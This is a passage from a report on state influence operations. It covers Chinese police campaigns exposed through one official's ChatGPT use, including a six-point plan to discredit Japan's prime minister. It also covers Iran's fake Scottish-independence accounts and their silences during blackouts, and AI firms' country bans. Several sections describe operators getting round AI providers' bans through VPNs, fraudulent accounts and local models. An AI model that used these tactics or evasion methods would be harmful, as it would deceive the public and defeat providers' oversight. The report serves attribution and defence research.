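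Blocking also creates demand for people who relay the blocked material. An interviewee from Ghana described a blogger who claimed to relay articles from The New York Times but had rewritten much of the content to attract readers. A language model would make this kind of forgery very easy.

These findings are evidence of what people perceive. The study did not observe any operation or check whether the information respondents called false was false. People who resent censorship may notice more falsehoods, or be quicker to call something false, which would produce the same gap between 62% and 19%. Hakami and colleagues recruited mainly students at an American university. Half of the survey respondents described censorship in the United States, often meaning moderation by platforms, and only four described Russia. The accounts are most useful as a list of mechanisms for other studies to test.

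### Who gains from the wall

China's firewall filters foreign influence operators just as it filters foreign newspapers, and few people in China will bypass it to reach either. Operators could instead plant material on domestic platforms. AI makes that material easy to write, but it does not supply an identity that the platform will accept. Zhang and Sastry note that China is moving towards a unique internet ID for every user, which would make fake accounts harder to open. The firewall therefore probably keeps out much foreign propaganda, though the studies of VPN use did not measure this. It also keeps out nearly all other foreign information, and a clumsy new block can undo some of the effect by prompting millions of people to find VPNs.

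Domestic propaganda usually benefits from blocking because it loses competitors. Russia's block of Telegram was an exception. In the second half of March 2026, pro-government channels lost about 40% of their views and opposition channels lost 17%, according to Novaya Gazeta figures cited by OSW. OSW attributes the difference to more of the opposition's readers already having VPNs. Golovchenko looked for the same outcome after Ukraine's VKontakte ban and did not find it. The Telegram comparison covers only two weeks. Many opposition readers also live abroad, where Telegram still worked, so the opposition's loss inside Russia was probably greater than 17%.

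The opposition did not gain in absolute terms either. IPI, an international press freedom association, explains that independent Russian outlets had relied on Telegram because readers could open it without a VPN. The readers they lost were probably the less committed ones, whom state television and Max can still reach. Pro-government channels can rebuild their audience on Max, an option their critics do not really have.

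The barriers also hamper outside researchers. Russian government sites were already refusing connections from American addresses in 2022, and Prospect describes an editor in Connecticut who had to use a VPN to read them. Now that large Russian services also restrict VPN users, a researcher may need a connection inside Russia that does not look like a VPN, which is hard to get and risky for whoever provides it. Public Telegram channels have been one of the best sources on Russian propaganda because anyone abroad can read and archive them. If channels aimed at Russians move to Max, investigators will see less of what the state tells its own people, but they will still see material meant for foreigners, including what Chinese police units post on platforms blocked in China.

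The filters are easier to study than the conversations behind them. The Great Firewall inspects traffic in both directions, so researchers abroad can send a banned name to a Chinese server and see whether the firewall resets the connection. This lets them learn which words the censors block, but not what people in China read instead.

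## Chinese police influence operations abroad

Researchers outside China can probe its internet filters, but they rarely see how the officials behind those filters plan propaganda for foreigners. In February 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had banned the ChatGPT account of a person linked to Chinese law enforcement, who had used the chatbot to edit status reports on "cyber special operations". These are covert campaigns against people the authorities consider hostile, both in China and abroad. Lyngaas's CNN article, *A Chinese official's use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation*, reports that the official used ChatGPT "like a diary".

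### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

The best-documented campaign in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) began in mid-October 2025. The user asked ChatGPT to help plan an operation to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister and had criticized the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. The user proposed six lines of attack:

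1. Post negative comments about Takaichi and amplify them.
2. Criticize her position on immigration, partly by sending Japanese politicians complaints from fake email accounts that posed as foreign residents.
3. Use fake accounts and real Japanese internet users to stir up anger about the cost of living.
4. Accuse her of far-right leanings.
5. Stir up anger about US tariffs, to distract from relations with China.
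6. Spread positive comments about conditions in Inner Mongolia.

ChatGPT refused. At the end of October, the user returned and asked it to polish a status report that covered the first five themes but not Inner Mongolia. The campaign had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT, and the refusal can have delayed it by two weeks at most. According to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026), OpenAI thinks the operators probably used Chinese models running on their own machines.

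The status report listed the campaign's hashtags, so investigators could search for them. OpenAI found small numbers of posts from late October with a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont" on X, Blogspot and Pixiv, a Japanese site for artists. The memes posted with it matched the plan. One showed Takaichi pasted into a photograph with a representative of a Japanese nationalist group, and another carried a complaint that American beef had taken half of Japan's market. A Pixiv account that posted only on 27 October had labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, though apparently none came from OpenAI's models.

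In November the same memes appeared under a second hashtag with the same meaning in more idiomatic Japanese. A YouTube channel posted one video under both hashtags, so the same operators had probably corrected their wording. After Takaichi suggested that Japan could offer military help if China attacked Taiwan, the accounts added criticism in English.

Hardly anyone saw this content. None of the YouTube videos had more than four views, the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108, and posts on X typically drew no response. The user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days, so investigators probably missed some of the activity.

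### What the user claimed and what OpenAI could check

The other status reports described a much larger effort. The user wrote that 300 operators in one province worked on influence operations and mentioned similar teams in others. They used thousands of accounts on Chinese networks such as Weibo and WeChat and on more than 300 foreign platforms. The user listed over 100 tactics, from flooding critics' discussions with irrelevant posts to harassing their families. Teams in the province had also experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two language models from China that anyone can download, and with YOLOv8, which recognizes objects in images.

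OpenAI compared these claims with what it could find on the open internet.

| What the user reported | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| A hashtag campaign against Takaichi | Both hashtags and matching memes, on accounts mostly created around late October |
| A false story that the dissident Jie Lijian had died, with an obituary and photos of a gravestone | A Voice of America report from 2023 about the same rumour, and an X account that posted an obituary at the time |
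| Thousands of complaints to X about the dissident Hui Bo, and dozens of accounts that imitated his | X had restricted his account and its search showed many imitations, but OpenAI could not see the complaints |
| Fake dissidents on Bluesky, to pre-empt the real ones | Five accounts resembling Hui's, all created on 5 December 2024 |
| Operators who posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident | No public evidence to check |
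| 300 operators in one province | No public evidence to check |
| Trials of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 | No confirmation, though OpenAI had earlier caught users in China who wanted open-weight models for monitoring social media |

The Takaichi campaign is the strongest match, because a rare hashtag in a private document later appeared publicly. For Jie and Hui, OpenAI confirmed that something like the reported event had happened, but not who was responsible. The user is the only source for the staffing figures. Ben Nimmo, who proposed the Breakout Scale and now investigates such operations for OpenAI, told reporters that the effort was "industrialized", a judgment that depends heavily on those figures.

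A police unit has reason to exaggerate its work to its superiors, so the user's unflattering numbers are easier to believe. In one update, the user recorded that the unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of those posts (under 0.3%) had received more than 300 shares or comments. Some of those shares may have come from other fake accounts.

Counting shares is a poor way to judge harassment, though, because a threat needs to reach only one person. An operation that silences a critic by frightening their family would still rank near the bottom of the Breakout Scale. The user reported that some dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up altogether. OpenAI could not confirm this in general, and found at the end of November 2025 that several of the named targets were still active on X.

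### The link to Spamouflage

Spamouflage is a long-running pro-China network that posts in bulk through fake accounts. Lawfare traces the name to a 2019 report by the research company Graphika, which saw a resemblance to spam campaigns. In August 2023 Meta removed a very large number of the network's accounts and attributed them to individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Marcellino (2023) note in *The United States Isn't Ready for the New Age of AI-Fueled Disinformation* that more than half a million Facebook users followed at least one of the network's accounts and that it used click farms in Vietnam and Brazil to boost its reach, but they judged its real-world results to be marginal.

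OpenAI connected the ChatGPT user to Spamouflage mainly through a website. The user wrote that the teams had built a site exposing the personal details of more than 20 dissidents, and called it a "pro-Japan exhibition hall". That phrase was also the logo of a site that OpenAI had publicly linked to Spamouflage in May 2024.

Another connection comes from an X account that posted five tweets with the first anti-Takaichi hashtag on 19 November 2025. Its only earlier activity was nine replies in January to Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known online as "Teacher Li", insulting him and the human-rights group Safeguard Defenders. Both appear as targets in the user's reports, and other investigators had already tied campaigns against both to China's public security forces. The campaign also used Blogspot and Pixiv, as Spamouflage had in 2023, but this is weaker evidence because anyone can open an account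 on those sites.

Together, these links make it likely that at least some of what researchers call Spamouflage is the foreign side of the cyber special operations. They do not show that one office runs all of it. The user described separate provincial teams, which could share targets and methods under different commanders. The network is still active. DFRLab reported in April 2026 that the network had targeted elections to the Tibetan parliament-in-exile.

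### Open platforms abroad, closed ones at home

A police operator in China can open an account on X, pose as a resident of Osaka and post to users around the world. China's firewall blocks X for ordinary users, but the state can let its own staff through. A foreign government that wanted to pose as a Chinese resident to reach people in China would need accounts on Weibo or WeChat, where Chinese companies enforce Chinese rules and the police can demand a user's records.

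Almost all the accounts and posts that OpenAI matched to the user's claims were on foreign platforms, even though the user described millions of posts on Chinese networks and only tens of thousands on foreign ones. Anyone can search X for a hashtag, and X can check who is behind an account. DiResta explains in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that platforms see IP addresses, login patterns and device information that outside researchers do not. Companies that answer to the Chinese government hold those records for the domestic posts.

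Even official Chinese sources can be hard to reach. *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall* (Brussee, 2026) tested 13,508 Chinese government websites from 14 countries and found more than half inaccessible from abroad. Only about 10% of the sites showed deliberate blocking of foreign visitors. Slow or fragmented networks caused most of the other failures, so the barrier is partly accidental. It still hinders researchers, who could use documents such as police tenders, staff notices and local reports to test a claim about 300 operators.

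The police can also act offline against people within their reach. The user described police arresting and interrogating a young woman in China suspected of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet. The user also described officers visiting a suspect's employer or landlord and making false accusations. A platform abroad can respond to the operators only by closing their accounts.

OpenAI learned about the domestic half of the operation because one operator used an American chatbot to polish reports. If the operator had used a model on a police computer instead, OpenAI would not have seen them.

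### Two campaigns about American AI

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two more groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China, which it calls "Data Center Bandwagon" and "Tech and Tariffs". Both groups wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, the script used on the mainland, and used VPNs because OpenAI does not serve China.

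OpenAI thinks the operators of Data Center Bandwagon worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients, so they were probably not police officers. They posed as Americans and complained that AI data centres were raising household electricity bills. For example, they had ChatGPT create comic strips about a grid operator's capacity auction, in which power suppliers are paid to be available at peak demand. They then posted the strips on X beside links to genuine news reports. They also asked ChatGPT for insults aimed at Teacher Li, but it refused to write them. In a work report about Facebook, they discussed building believable everyday personas, buying advertisements and keeping backup accounts.

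Tech and Tariffs has a stronger, though unproven, connection to the police. Its operators used the vocabulary of China's public security system and asked for assessments of protests and police-related incidents. One called the accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated commenters. They requested short comments in bulk, and cartoons about US trade policy that showed Donald Trump but never Xi Jinping. OpenAI could not establish which institution they worked for. It linked their X accounts to a second set that falsely claimed hackers had stolen ChatGPT users' data. It made the link because the second set repeatedly reposted and promoted the campaign's accounts, and both sets quoted the same post within hours.

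OpenAI placed Tech and Tariffs in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale and found no meaningful spread of Data Center Bandwagon either. An independent check supports the finding on Data Center Bandwagon. In August 2026, X said it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, 200 of which had posted about AI and energy policy. Linvill, the Clemson researcher who tracked Storm-1516, searched an archive of suspended accounts for one of the campaign's hashtags. According to TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*, he found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it.

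Many Americans had reached the same opinion on their own. A University of Pennsylvania survey that August found 61% opposed to new data centres in their area. Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, told reporters that every report he had seen on Chinese data-centre propaganda came from a technology company with a "vested interest" in building them. Linvill's search confirms that the accounts existed, and the companies' interest doesn't make their findings false. But X's figure of 200,000 was easy to misuse. DiResta points out that politicians were already citing it as if all the accounts had campaigned against data centres. She adds that X has not said how much engagement the 200 accounts got or what the others did.

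### Writing for foreigners from behind a firewall

The firewall might weaken these operations by leaving the people who write the content ignorant of their audience. Defense One (2023) argued that censorship and the blocking of foreign media had put China at a disadvantage to Russia in disinformation. *The Rise of Generative AI* (Marcellino, Beauchamp-Mustafaga et al., 2023), a paper from the US research organization RAND, found that Chinese military researchers "routinely complain" that the army lacks staff with enough foreign-language skill and cross-cultural understanding (quoted in The Washington Times, 2023). That evidence concerns the army, but the police operations show similar weaknesses. The first Takaichi hashtag was unidiomatic, and the meme about American beef had a headline in Chinese, though it was meant for a Japanese audience.

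The same clumsiness appeared before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Graphika's *The #Americans* describes three sets of accounts on X linked to Spamouflage, some of which posed as American voters. One account posted both for and against Trump and also supported the American Communist Party. All three sets used the wide commas and full stops that a Chinese-language keyboard produces. A language model would normally get the punctuation right, so people were probably still typing some of the posts.

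This evidence does not prove that the firewall causes such mistakes. People everywhere make them in a second language, and these operators spend their working days on foreign platforms. The experiment with students in Beijing suggests a possible connection, since free access to foreign news had little effect on people who had never learned to want it. An operator who grew up with the same habits may know how to use X without knowing what annoys American voters.

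AI translation should reduce this handicap, and there are signs that operators are using it. *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, a study by the US contractor Two Six Technologies, found that pro-China fake accounts on X shifted from Chinese towards English between 2024 and 2026 and doubled the share of their original posts with images. Their audience did not grow to match. The typical Chinese or Russian account got one like, share or reply for every 3 to 50 posts. The study excluded accounts that never mention China or Russia, so it would have missed the best-disguised ones.

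Poor writing is therefore probably not the main reason for these failures. In a separate case from February, OpenAI found that a user linked to Rybar, a Russian network, had generated seven tweets from one prompt, six of which appeared on different X accounts. The tweet from an account with more than 600,000 followers got over 150,000 views, while the one from an account with 827 followers got 57. Because the same model and prompt produced both tweets, audience size probably explains most of the difference. Data Center Bandwagon used ChatGPT to write in English about a popular grievance, but its accounts had no followers and X suspended them almost at once.

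Chinese operators occasionally find an audience. Michigan Public (2024) reported that a single Spamouflage video on TikTok had 1.5 million views before it came down. Some operators also now acquire accounts that already have followers, which gives them an audience that better translation does not provide. One account Graphika examined had belonged to a page about Philippine culture with more than 200,000 followers, and the operators had bought, hijacked or otherwise obtained it.

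The firewall benefits the operators most clearly by hiding their domestic work and making their claims hard to test, whether or not they write well. Their language handicap also disappears when they target Chinese dissidents abroad, the main focus of the status reports. The operators share the dissidents' language, know what will frighten them and can often find their relatives.

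## Iran's internet blackouts and the accounts that fell silent

China's firewall is always on, so it gives few clues about who works behind it. Iran's government also cuts off almost the whole country in a crisis. When it did so in June 2025, dozens of X accounts that posed as Scottish independence supporters stopped posting for about 16 days. Journalists and politicians took the silence as proof that Iran ran the accounts. The strength of that evidence depends on how investigators chose the accounts and whether the people behind them had lost their connections.

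### What investigators already knew

Clemson University had linked accounts like these to Iran nine months earlier. Linvill and Warren (2024), in *What's Hiding Under the Kilt?*, described more than 80 X accounts that had made about 250,000 posts since late 2021. The accounts posed as Britons, mostly young women, and posted about Scottish independence, left-wing British politics and, from October 2023, the war in Gaza. In early 2024 they produced at least 4% of the posts on X that mentioned Scottish independence, four to five times the share from the Scottish National Party's official account.

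The researchers judged that the accounts were run by or for the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the military force that protects Iran's regime. Their main evidence was an apparently invented story about American whistleblowers at a naval base in Souda Bay, Crete. It appeared in November 2023 on a website that shared an IP address with three sites Microsoft had attributed to Iran. The only X accounts that spread it were the fake Britons, who used hashtags nobody else used, and a group that commented in Persian. IUVM Press then ran the same text. The US Justice Department had seized ten of that outlet's domains in 2020, saying they served the IRGC.

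This evidence connects the accounts to an organisation but does not show where the operators were. It also does not depend on any blackout. Clemson listed an account only if it met several tests, including sharing the network's own images and posting nearly in sync with at least three other accounts.

### How Iran disconnects, and who stays online

Most of Iran's foreign traffic passes through one state-owned carrier, the Telecommunication Infrastructure Company. A research institute has a separate link, which the state also censors (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026, *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown*). The government has also built the National Information Network, a domestic system that can keep local services running when the global internet is unreachable.

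In 2019 the carrier withdrew many of the routes that tell foreign networks how to reach Iranian addresses. The share of those addresses visible worldwide fell from 85.1% to 54.7%, according to *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (2026). In the later shutdowns the paper covers, the carrier left the routes in place and discarded the traffic instead. Monitoring that checks only the routes would therefore show Iran as connected.

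Filtering at the gateway also makes exceptions easy. Approved users get "white SIMs", phone lines with unfiltered access, or a service called Internet Pro. According to ASL19's *Internet Shutdown For The Many, Access For The Few* (2026), the government's spokesperson confirmed in March 2026 that access went to those "who can better deliver the message". When an American interviewer asked the foreign minister why he was still online, he replied, "Because I'm the voice of Iranians."

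ASL19, a digital-rights group, followed 97 verified X accounts based in Iran. Between 8 and 18 January 2026, 64 of them kept posting, at about two posts a day each. In the wartime shutdown that began on 28 February, 90 accounts averaged about eight a day. Many accounts can therefore stay online during a shutdown, and more did so in the wartime shutdown than in January. However, ASL19 drew its sample from a website that tracks accounts with privileged access, so these figures cannot be used to estimate what share of Iran's propagandists stay online. Aceto and colleagues report that in the first phase of the January shutdown the authorities cut off even SIM cards with privileged access.

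### Two silences, and a shutdown without one

| Shutdown | Connections | Accounts |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025, war with Israel | Short cuts on 13 and 17 June, a longer shutdown from 18 to 25 June | Scottish-themed accounts silent for about 16 days from 12 or 13 June |
| January 2026, protests | Near-total blackout from the evening of 8 January, first signs of return on 18 January | Accounts in the same network silent again |
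| February to May 2026, war with the US and Israel | 88 days almost entirely offline | About 60 accounts in a newly exposed network switched to war propaganda within a day |

The UK Defence Journal, a British news site, reported the first time the accounts fell silent. One account it tracked, "fiona", called itself a "proud Scottish lass" and had more than 2,300 followers, including some Scottish politicians. When the account resumed posting, it praised Iran's resistance to the United States for a few days and then returned to posting about Scottish independence.

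The accounts' silence matches Iran's shutdown less closely than most retellings suggest. Belson's *Shutdown season* uses traffic to the internet company Cloudflare to time the cuts. The interruption on 13 June lasted two and a half hours. The near-complete loss of traffic ran only from 18 to 21 June, and traffic was back to normal on 25 June, about four days before the accounts returned. The UK Defence Journal, citing the monitoring group NetBlocks, reported that connectivity was below 5% by 14 June, but Cloudflare's data do not support that figure.

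The internet blackout can therefore explain only part of the 16-day silence, although it is the popular explanation. Israel was bombing Iran, and the operators may have fled their offices, lost electricity or received other orders. All of these explanations still tie the accounts to Iran.

The January blackout is easier to link to the accounts' silence because there was no bombing at the time that could also explain it. Foreign traffic collapsed in just over two hours on the evening of 8 January. In the days before, the accounts had been posting wild fabrications about Scotland. "Jake", a self-described "Scottish lad", claimed that crowds had trapped a London-appointed governor general in his residence. In his last message before he too stopped posting, he called 8 January "the day the United Kingdom ceased to exist in the hearts of Scots", according to the UK Defence Journal.

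### What X's labels add

In November 2025, between the two silences, X began to show where accounts were based and which country's app store had supplied the app. The UK Defence Journal found that the Scottish-themed accounts it was tracking had connected through the Iranian app store while using VPN servers in the Netherlands. BBC's *How X's new location feature exposed big US politics accounts* also identified pro-independence accounts that were using the platform from Iran, according to X's data. Linvill checked accounts he had long suspected and told Huo (2025) of NPR that one was "Connected via Iran Android App".

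The two labels can mislead for different reasons. X infers an account's base partly from its IP address, so a VPN or a trip abroad can change the location shown. Euronews (2025) noted that X warns the location may be wrong. O'Malley, in *The Twitter/X account geolocation feature should be treated with scepticism*, criticised the BBC for relying on the feature without checking it. The app-store label is harder to change by accident, but it could still mislead about an Iranian who moved to Glasgow and kept an old phone. Some accounts show only a broad region such as "West Asia".

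Clemson's later work shows how incomplete the labels are. Of 47 X accounts in the network it exposed in March 2026, five showed the Iranian app and ten the West Asian one, according to The Jerusalem Post. The other 32 evidently showed neither. A label can therefore support a case that already has other evidence, but a missing label does not rule an account out. Careless operators sometimes provide that other evidence. *How Iran-linked social media accounts faked Irish and Scottish profiles* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2026) describes a supposedly British account that copied another's post and left a Farsi character at the start of a hashtag.

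### How far a silence should move a belief

Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh the silence:

odds after = odds before × (chance of silence if run from Iran ÷ chance of silence if not)

As an invented example, suppose that 5,000 accounts post about Scottish independence every day and 50 of them are run from Iran. During a 16-day shutdown, 80% of those 50 fall silent, and 4% of the others happen to stop over the same days because of holidays, illness or boredom. The fraction in the formula is then 0.80 ÷ 0.04, or 20.

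Forty Iranian accounts would fall silent alongside 198 genuine ones, so a silent account picked at random would have only a 17% chance of being Iranian.

If there were a second shutdown, a second silence would be weaker evidence than the first, because a person who has taken one long break from X is more likely than average to take another. If 20% of the genuine accounts that stopped the first time stop again, and 80% of the Iranian ones do, the second silence multiplies the odds by 4 rather than 20. That leaves 32 Iranian accounts and about 40 genuine ones.

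| Belief before any silence | After one | After two |
|---|---|---|
| 1%: any account that posts about independence | 17% | 45% |
| 20%: an account with a stolen photo and no traceable owner | 83% | 95% |
| 80%: an account already tied to the network by other evidence | 99% | Over 99% |

At these rates, silence during a blackout can make it nearly certain that an already strongly suspected account is Iranian, but even silence during two blackouts is not enough to identify an Iranian account among thousands of ordinary ones.

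If 40 apparently unrelated accounts all stop posting on the same day, chance is a very unlikely explanation, and one operator probably controls them all. Their silences then count as a single piece of evidence about where that operator is. Suppose an operator in Iran had an 80% chance of pausing on those dates and an operator elsewhere had a 5% chance. The silence would favour Iran by 16 to 1 (0.80 ÷ 0.05), whether the operator ran 40 accounts or 400. A second pause on Iran's dates would be another coincidence if the operator were elsewhere, so it would strengthen the case for Iran much more than it does with a single account. Neither pause would rule out a contractor abroad who stops when Tehran does.

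### Accounts chosen after the fact

This reasoning holds only if investigators picked the accounts before they went quiet. If someone searches X in July for pro-independence accounts that were silent in June, every account found will have been silent, so the silence can't be used to tell Iranian accounts from Scottish ones. In the invented example, such a search would turn up 198 innocent people.

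Clemson's list avoids this problem because it was public in September 2024. The UK Defence Journal says its "dozens" of silent accounts were a subset of that list, and that every account in the small sample it was tracking stopped. It does not say how many of the accounts on the full list that were still active in June 2025 kept posting. A proper test would need that number and the share of comparable genuine accounts that went quiet.

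The best-known figures come from Cyabra, an Israeli company that sells software for detecting fake accounts. Cyabra's *The Bot Network Collapse That Exposed Iran’s Influence Operation* reports that 26% of the profiles it examined in discussions of Scottish independence were fake. It says these profiles published more than 3,000 posts in six weeks and that "hundreds" of them stopped posting on 13 June. Cyabra's own product classified the profiles as fake, and the page ends with an advertisement for the company's detection platform.

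The Times of Israel's *Report claims to expose Iran-backed bots targeting UK that went dark* gives the sample as 5,083 accounts, so 26% is about 1,320. Across those accounts, 3,000 posts in six weeks is little more than two each, or about one every 18 days. An account that posts that rarely will often be quiet for 16 days even without a blackout, so investigators could learn very little from the average account's silence. The busiest accounts could still be informative, since posting was presumably uneven and Cyabra may have counted only posts on the topic.

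Some public statements overstated Cyabra's findings. West reported in the UK Defence Journal that Emily Thornberry, who chairs the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee, told a hearing that 1,300 bot accounts "went dark" when Iran's internet failed for the second time. That number matches Cyabra's count of fake profiles from the summer of 2025, not a count of accounts that fell silent in January. The New Arab's *UK says pro-indy Scotland X accounts went silent as Iran cut net* (2026) likewise links the number to June. A UK Defence Journal headline had also misreported 26% of profiles as 26% of posts "by Iran". The Jerusalem Post reported Cyabra as saying that the accounts silent in January were the same ones that had stopped in June. If Cyabra set the list of accounts before the January blackout, that overlap is much stronger evidence than the 1,300 figure.

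### Operators who stay online

The calculation was also based on the assumption that 80% of Iranian operators lose their connection. If most have white SIMs, the figure might be 20%, and an account's silence would multiply the odds that it is Iranian by 5 instead of 20. An account that kept posting would then be almost as likely to be Iranian as it seemed before the blackout.

In *From Texas to Tehran*, Murray and Linvill (2026) exposed another network of at least 62 accounts linked to the IRGC, some posing as Scots and Irish people and others as Latina women in the Americas. Within 24 hours of the first American and Israeli strikes on 28 February 2026, accounts across the network dropped their local causes and began to praise Iran's war effort. Iran was under a national internet shutdown at the time, so a test that looked for accounts falling silent would have missed them.

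These operators may have been given better internet connections after January, or some may have worked abroad. Access was uneven even in January. The National (2026) reported on a phishing campaign against Iran's critics abroad that continued while the Scottish-themed accounts were quiet. In the spring the accounts stayed online, so investigators could see them suddenly change subject, which exposed the network.

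The Iranian accounts don't discredit people who support Scottish independence. If the accounts wrote 4% of the posts on the subject, or even several times that, other people wrote most of them. Ella Murray of Clemson told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that real Scottish and Irish people had interacted with the accounts, which is what an operator hopes for when choosing an already popular cause. In the Scottish Parliament, the Conservative Murdo Fraser asked whether ministers should worry that Iran was backing their central policy. Angus Robertson, the external affairs secretary, warned against smearing sincere supporters, according to the UK Defence Journal. Fraser's question was fair, but it has no bearing on whether independence is a good idea. Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, cautioned the Commons committee that attempted interference is not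 evidence of an effect.

### The part that AI played

AI's proven role in these accounts is small. Linvill and Warren thought in 2024 that nearly all the profile photos were stolen from real people and that a handful were probably AI-generated. The UK Defence Journal based its claim that "fiona" had an AI-generated portrait on the picture's smoothness and asymmetry, which people often misjudge. After the war began, the newer network also shared an AI-generated image of a wrecked American base.

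The evidence suggests that people wrote the text. Clemson's March 2026 study found human slips and "no sign of being written by a large language model", and Linvill told PolitiFact that campaigns of this kind create their accounts "by hand". Readers cannot reliably spot a good model's writing, however, which weakens this evidence. The best evidence of machine-written posts concerns a similar operation. OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) describes users who asked ChatGPT in Persian for batches of tweets on Scottish independence and other causes, but nobody has shown that the same accounts fell silent. Inferring an Iranian operator from an account's silence works equally well whether a person or a model wrote the posts, as long as the operator needs a connection in Iran to publish them.

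### What the evidence cost

The January shutdown began during the largest protests in Iran's modern history, and security forces killed protesters while most of the country was offline. The official death toll was 3,117. Rights groups and the UN's special rapporteur thought the number could reach the tens of thousands, according to Iran International's *How Tehran whitewashes its crimes abroad*. Al-Monitor (2026) cited the conflicting figures as a sign of how badly the blackout had damaged verification. Videos came out slowly, when people managed to get online for a few minutes and posted them under a Persian phrase meaning "I'm connected".

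The blackouts distorted reporting from Iran as well as reducing it. ASL19, citing the fact-checkers at Factnameh, notes that most independent Telegram channels fell silent in January while state-linked ones carried on. The approved accounts on X blamed the unrest on the CIA and Mossad. In March, ASL19 examined a hashtag celebrating Mojtaba Khamenei's appointment as supreme leader. Its report *How Whitelisted Accounts Shape the Narrative During Iran's Internet Blackout* (2026) found that X labelled nearly 48% of the 1,256 accounts using the hashtag as based in Iran, when almost nobody there could get online. A foreign reader could easily have mistaken their posts for Iranian public opinion.

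The third shutdown lasted from 28 February to 26 May. Traffic the next day was only 40% of its earlier level, according to Cloudflare's *Natural disasters and government interference*. In June, ACLED's *Has Iran really restored internet access?* (2026) found that connections were still extremely slow and that the VPNs many Iranians had relied on no longer worked or cost too much.

However, investigators became more confident about some accounts that Clemson had already tied to the IRGC. X could have provided better evidence at any time, because it held the connection data behind its labels long before it published the labels. Many of the accounts that Clemson named in 2024 were still online in 2025. X suspended most of the newer network's accounts only after Clemson's March 2026 report, by which time they had published 59,403 original posts.

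## AI companies' country bans and the use of open-weight models

A company that supplies an AI model can sometimes observe an influence operation while its operators are still planning it, whereas X can observe one only once its accounts exist. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google refuse to serve several of the countries where these operators work. If the bans push operators towards open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, the companies will no longer be able to observe them. Unlike most of the research on Ukraine's and the EU's bans, the evidence on this question concerns AI directly, but the AI companies produced much of it.

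### Which countries the companies exclude

All three companies publish lists of the places they serve, and the lists have left out mainland China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. China also blocks ChatGPT with its own firewall.

Anthropic has explained its country bans more fully than OpenAI or Google. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) cites "legal, regulatory, and security risks" and argues that authoritarian governments can force companies under their control to share data or help intelligence services. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to cover ownership as well as location. It now refuses any company, wherever it operates, that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in excluded regions, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. The Decoder, a German AI news site, names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as the targets and notes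 that Chinese firms had been using subsidiaries in Singapore to get access. For OpenAI and Google, US sanctions are an obvious reason to exclude Iran and North Korea.

Anthropic's stated concerns are espionage, military use and rival AI development. Any effect on propaganda is a by-product.

People can also get around the bans. Anthropic says that Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, used over 3,500 fraudulent accounts to have more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). At the peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, each account averaged roughly 800. Anthropic believes the purpose was to train other models on Claude's answers, which is unrelated to propaganda. But if traffic on that scale can get through, a propagandist who wants only 30 tweets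 can get through too.

Anthropic also alleges that two Chinese AI companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, passed some of their customers' live conversations to Claude. If so, some users of Chinese chatbots were unknowingly using an American one.

### Recognizing an account behind a VPN

A VPN hides a user's location but not what the user writes. In OpenAI's 2026 cases, people who posed online as Americans or as Western journalists wrote their instructions in Russian, Persian or Simplified Chinese. One group asked ChatGPT, in Russian, to remove any sign that the writer was Russian.

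What users write can reveal more about them than the language they write in. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes three Iranian operations whose users connected through VPNs but repeatedly named their locations, institutions and jobs in conversation. Their documents also had official branding in the footers. Anthropic checked these details against public sources and tied each operation to a state propaganda body, such as the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization.

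Language alone is much weaker evidence, because millions of Russian speakers live outside Russia. An account that prompts in Russian while posing as an American is probably deceiving somebody, but its operator could be in Tel Aviv or Riga. Working hours, which vary by time zone, are another possible clue, but the published evidence in these cases consists mainly of language and content. The companies also have connection and payment records that they rarely publish, so outsiders have to trust them for part of the attribution.

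### The International Burke Institute

The International Burke Institute calls itself an "expert community" based in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) reports that ChatGPT users very likely in Russia promoted it. They generated comments, mostly in English, and posted them on Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn. Some accounts carried the institute's name, and others posed as ordinary people and posted little except its articles.

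The institute's website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts and ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. OpenAI looked at 36 articles linked to the listed experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The site credited one, on migration policy, to Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food science. OpenAI thinks the operators misattributed articles to hide the articles' origins, but this case may have been a mix-up, because one of the article's real authors is Kate Hooper.

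Fortune (2026) found that some of the listed experts had died before the institute existed, and that one living author did not know the site was using her name. In a statement, the institute rejected the idea that it was not a legitimate think tank. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that the statement was unsigned and did not address UNICEF's denial that it was a partner.

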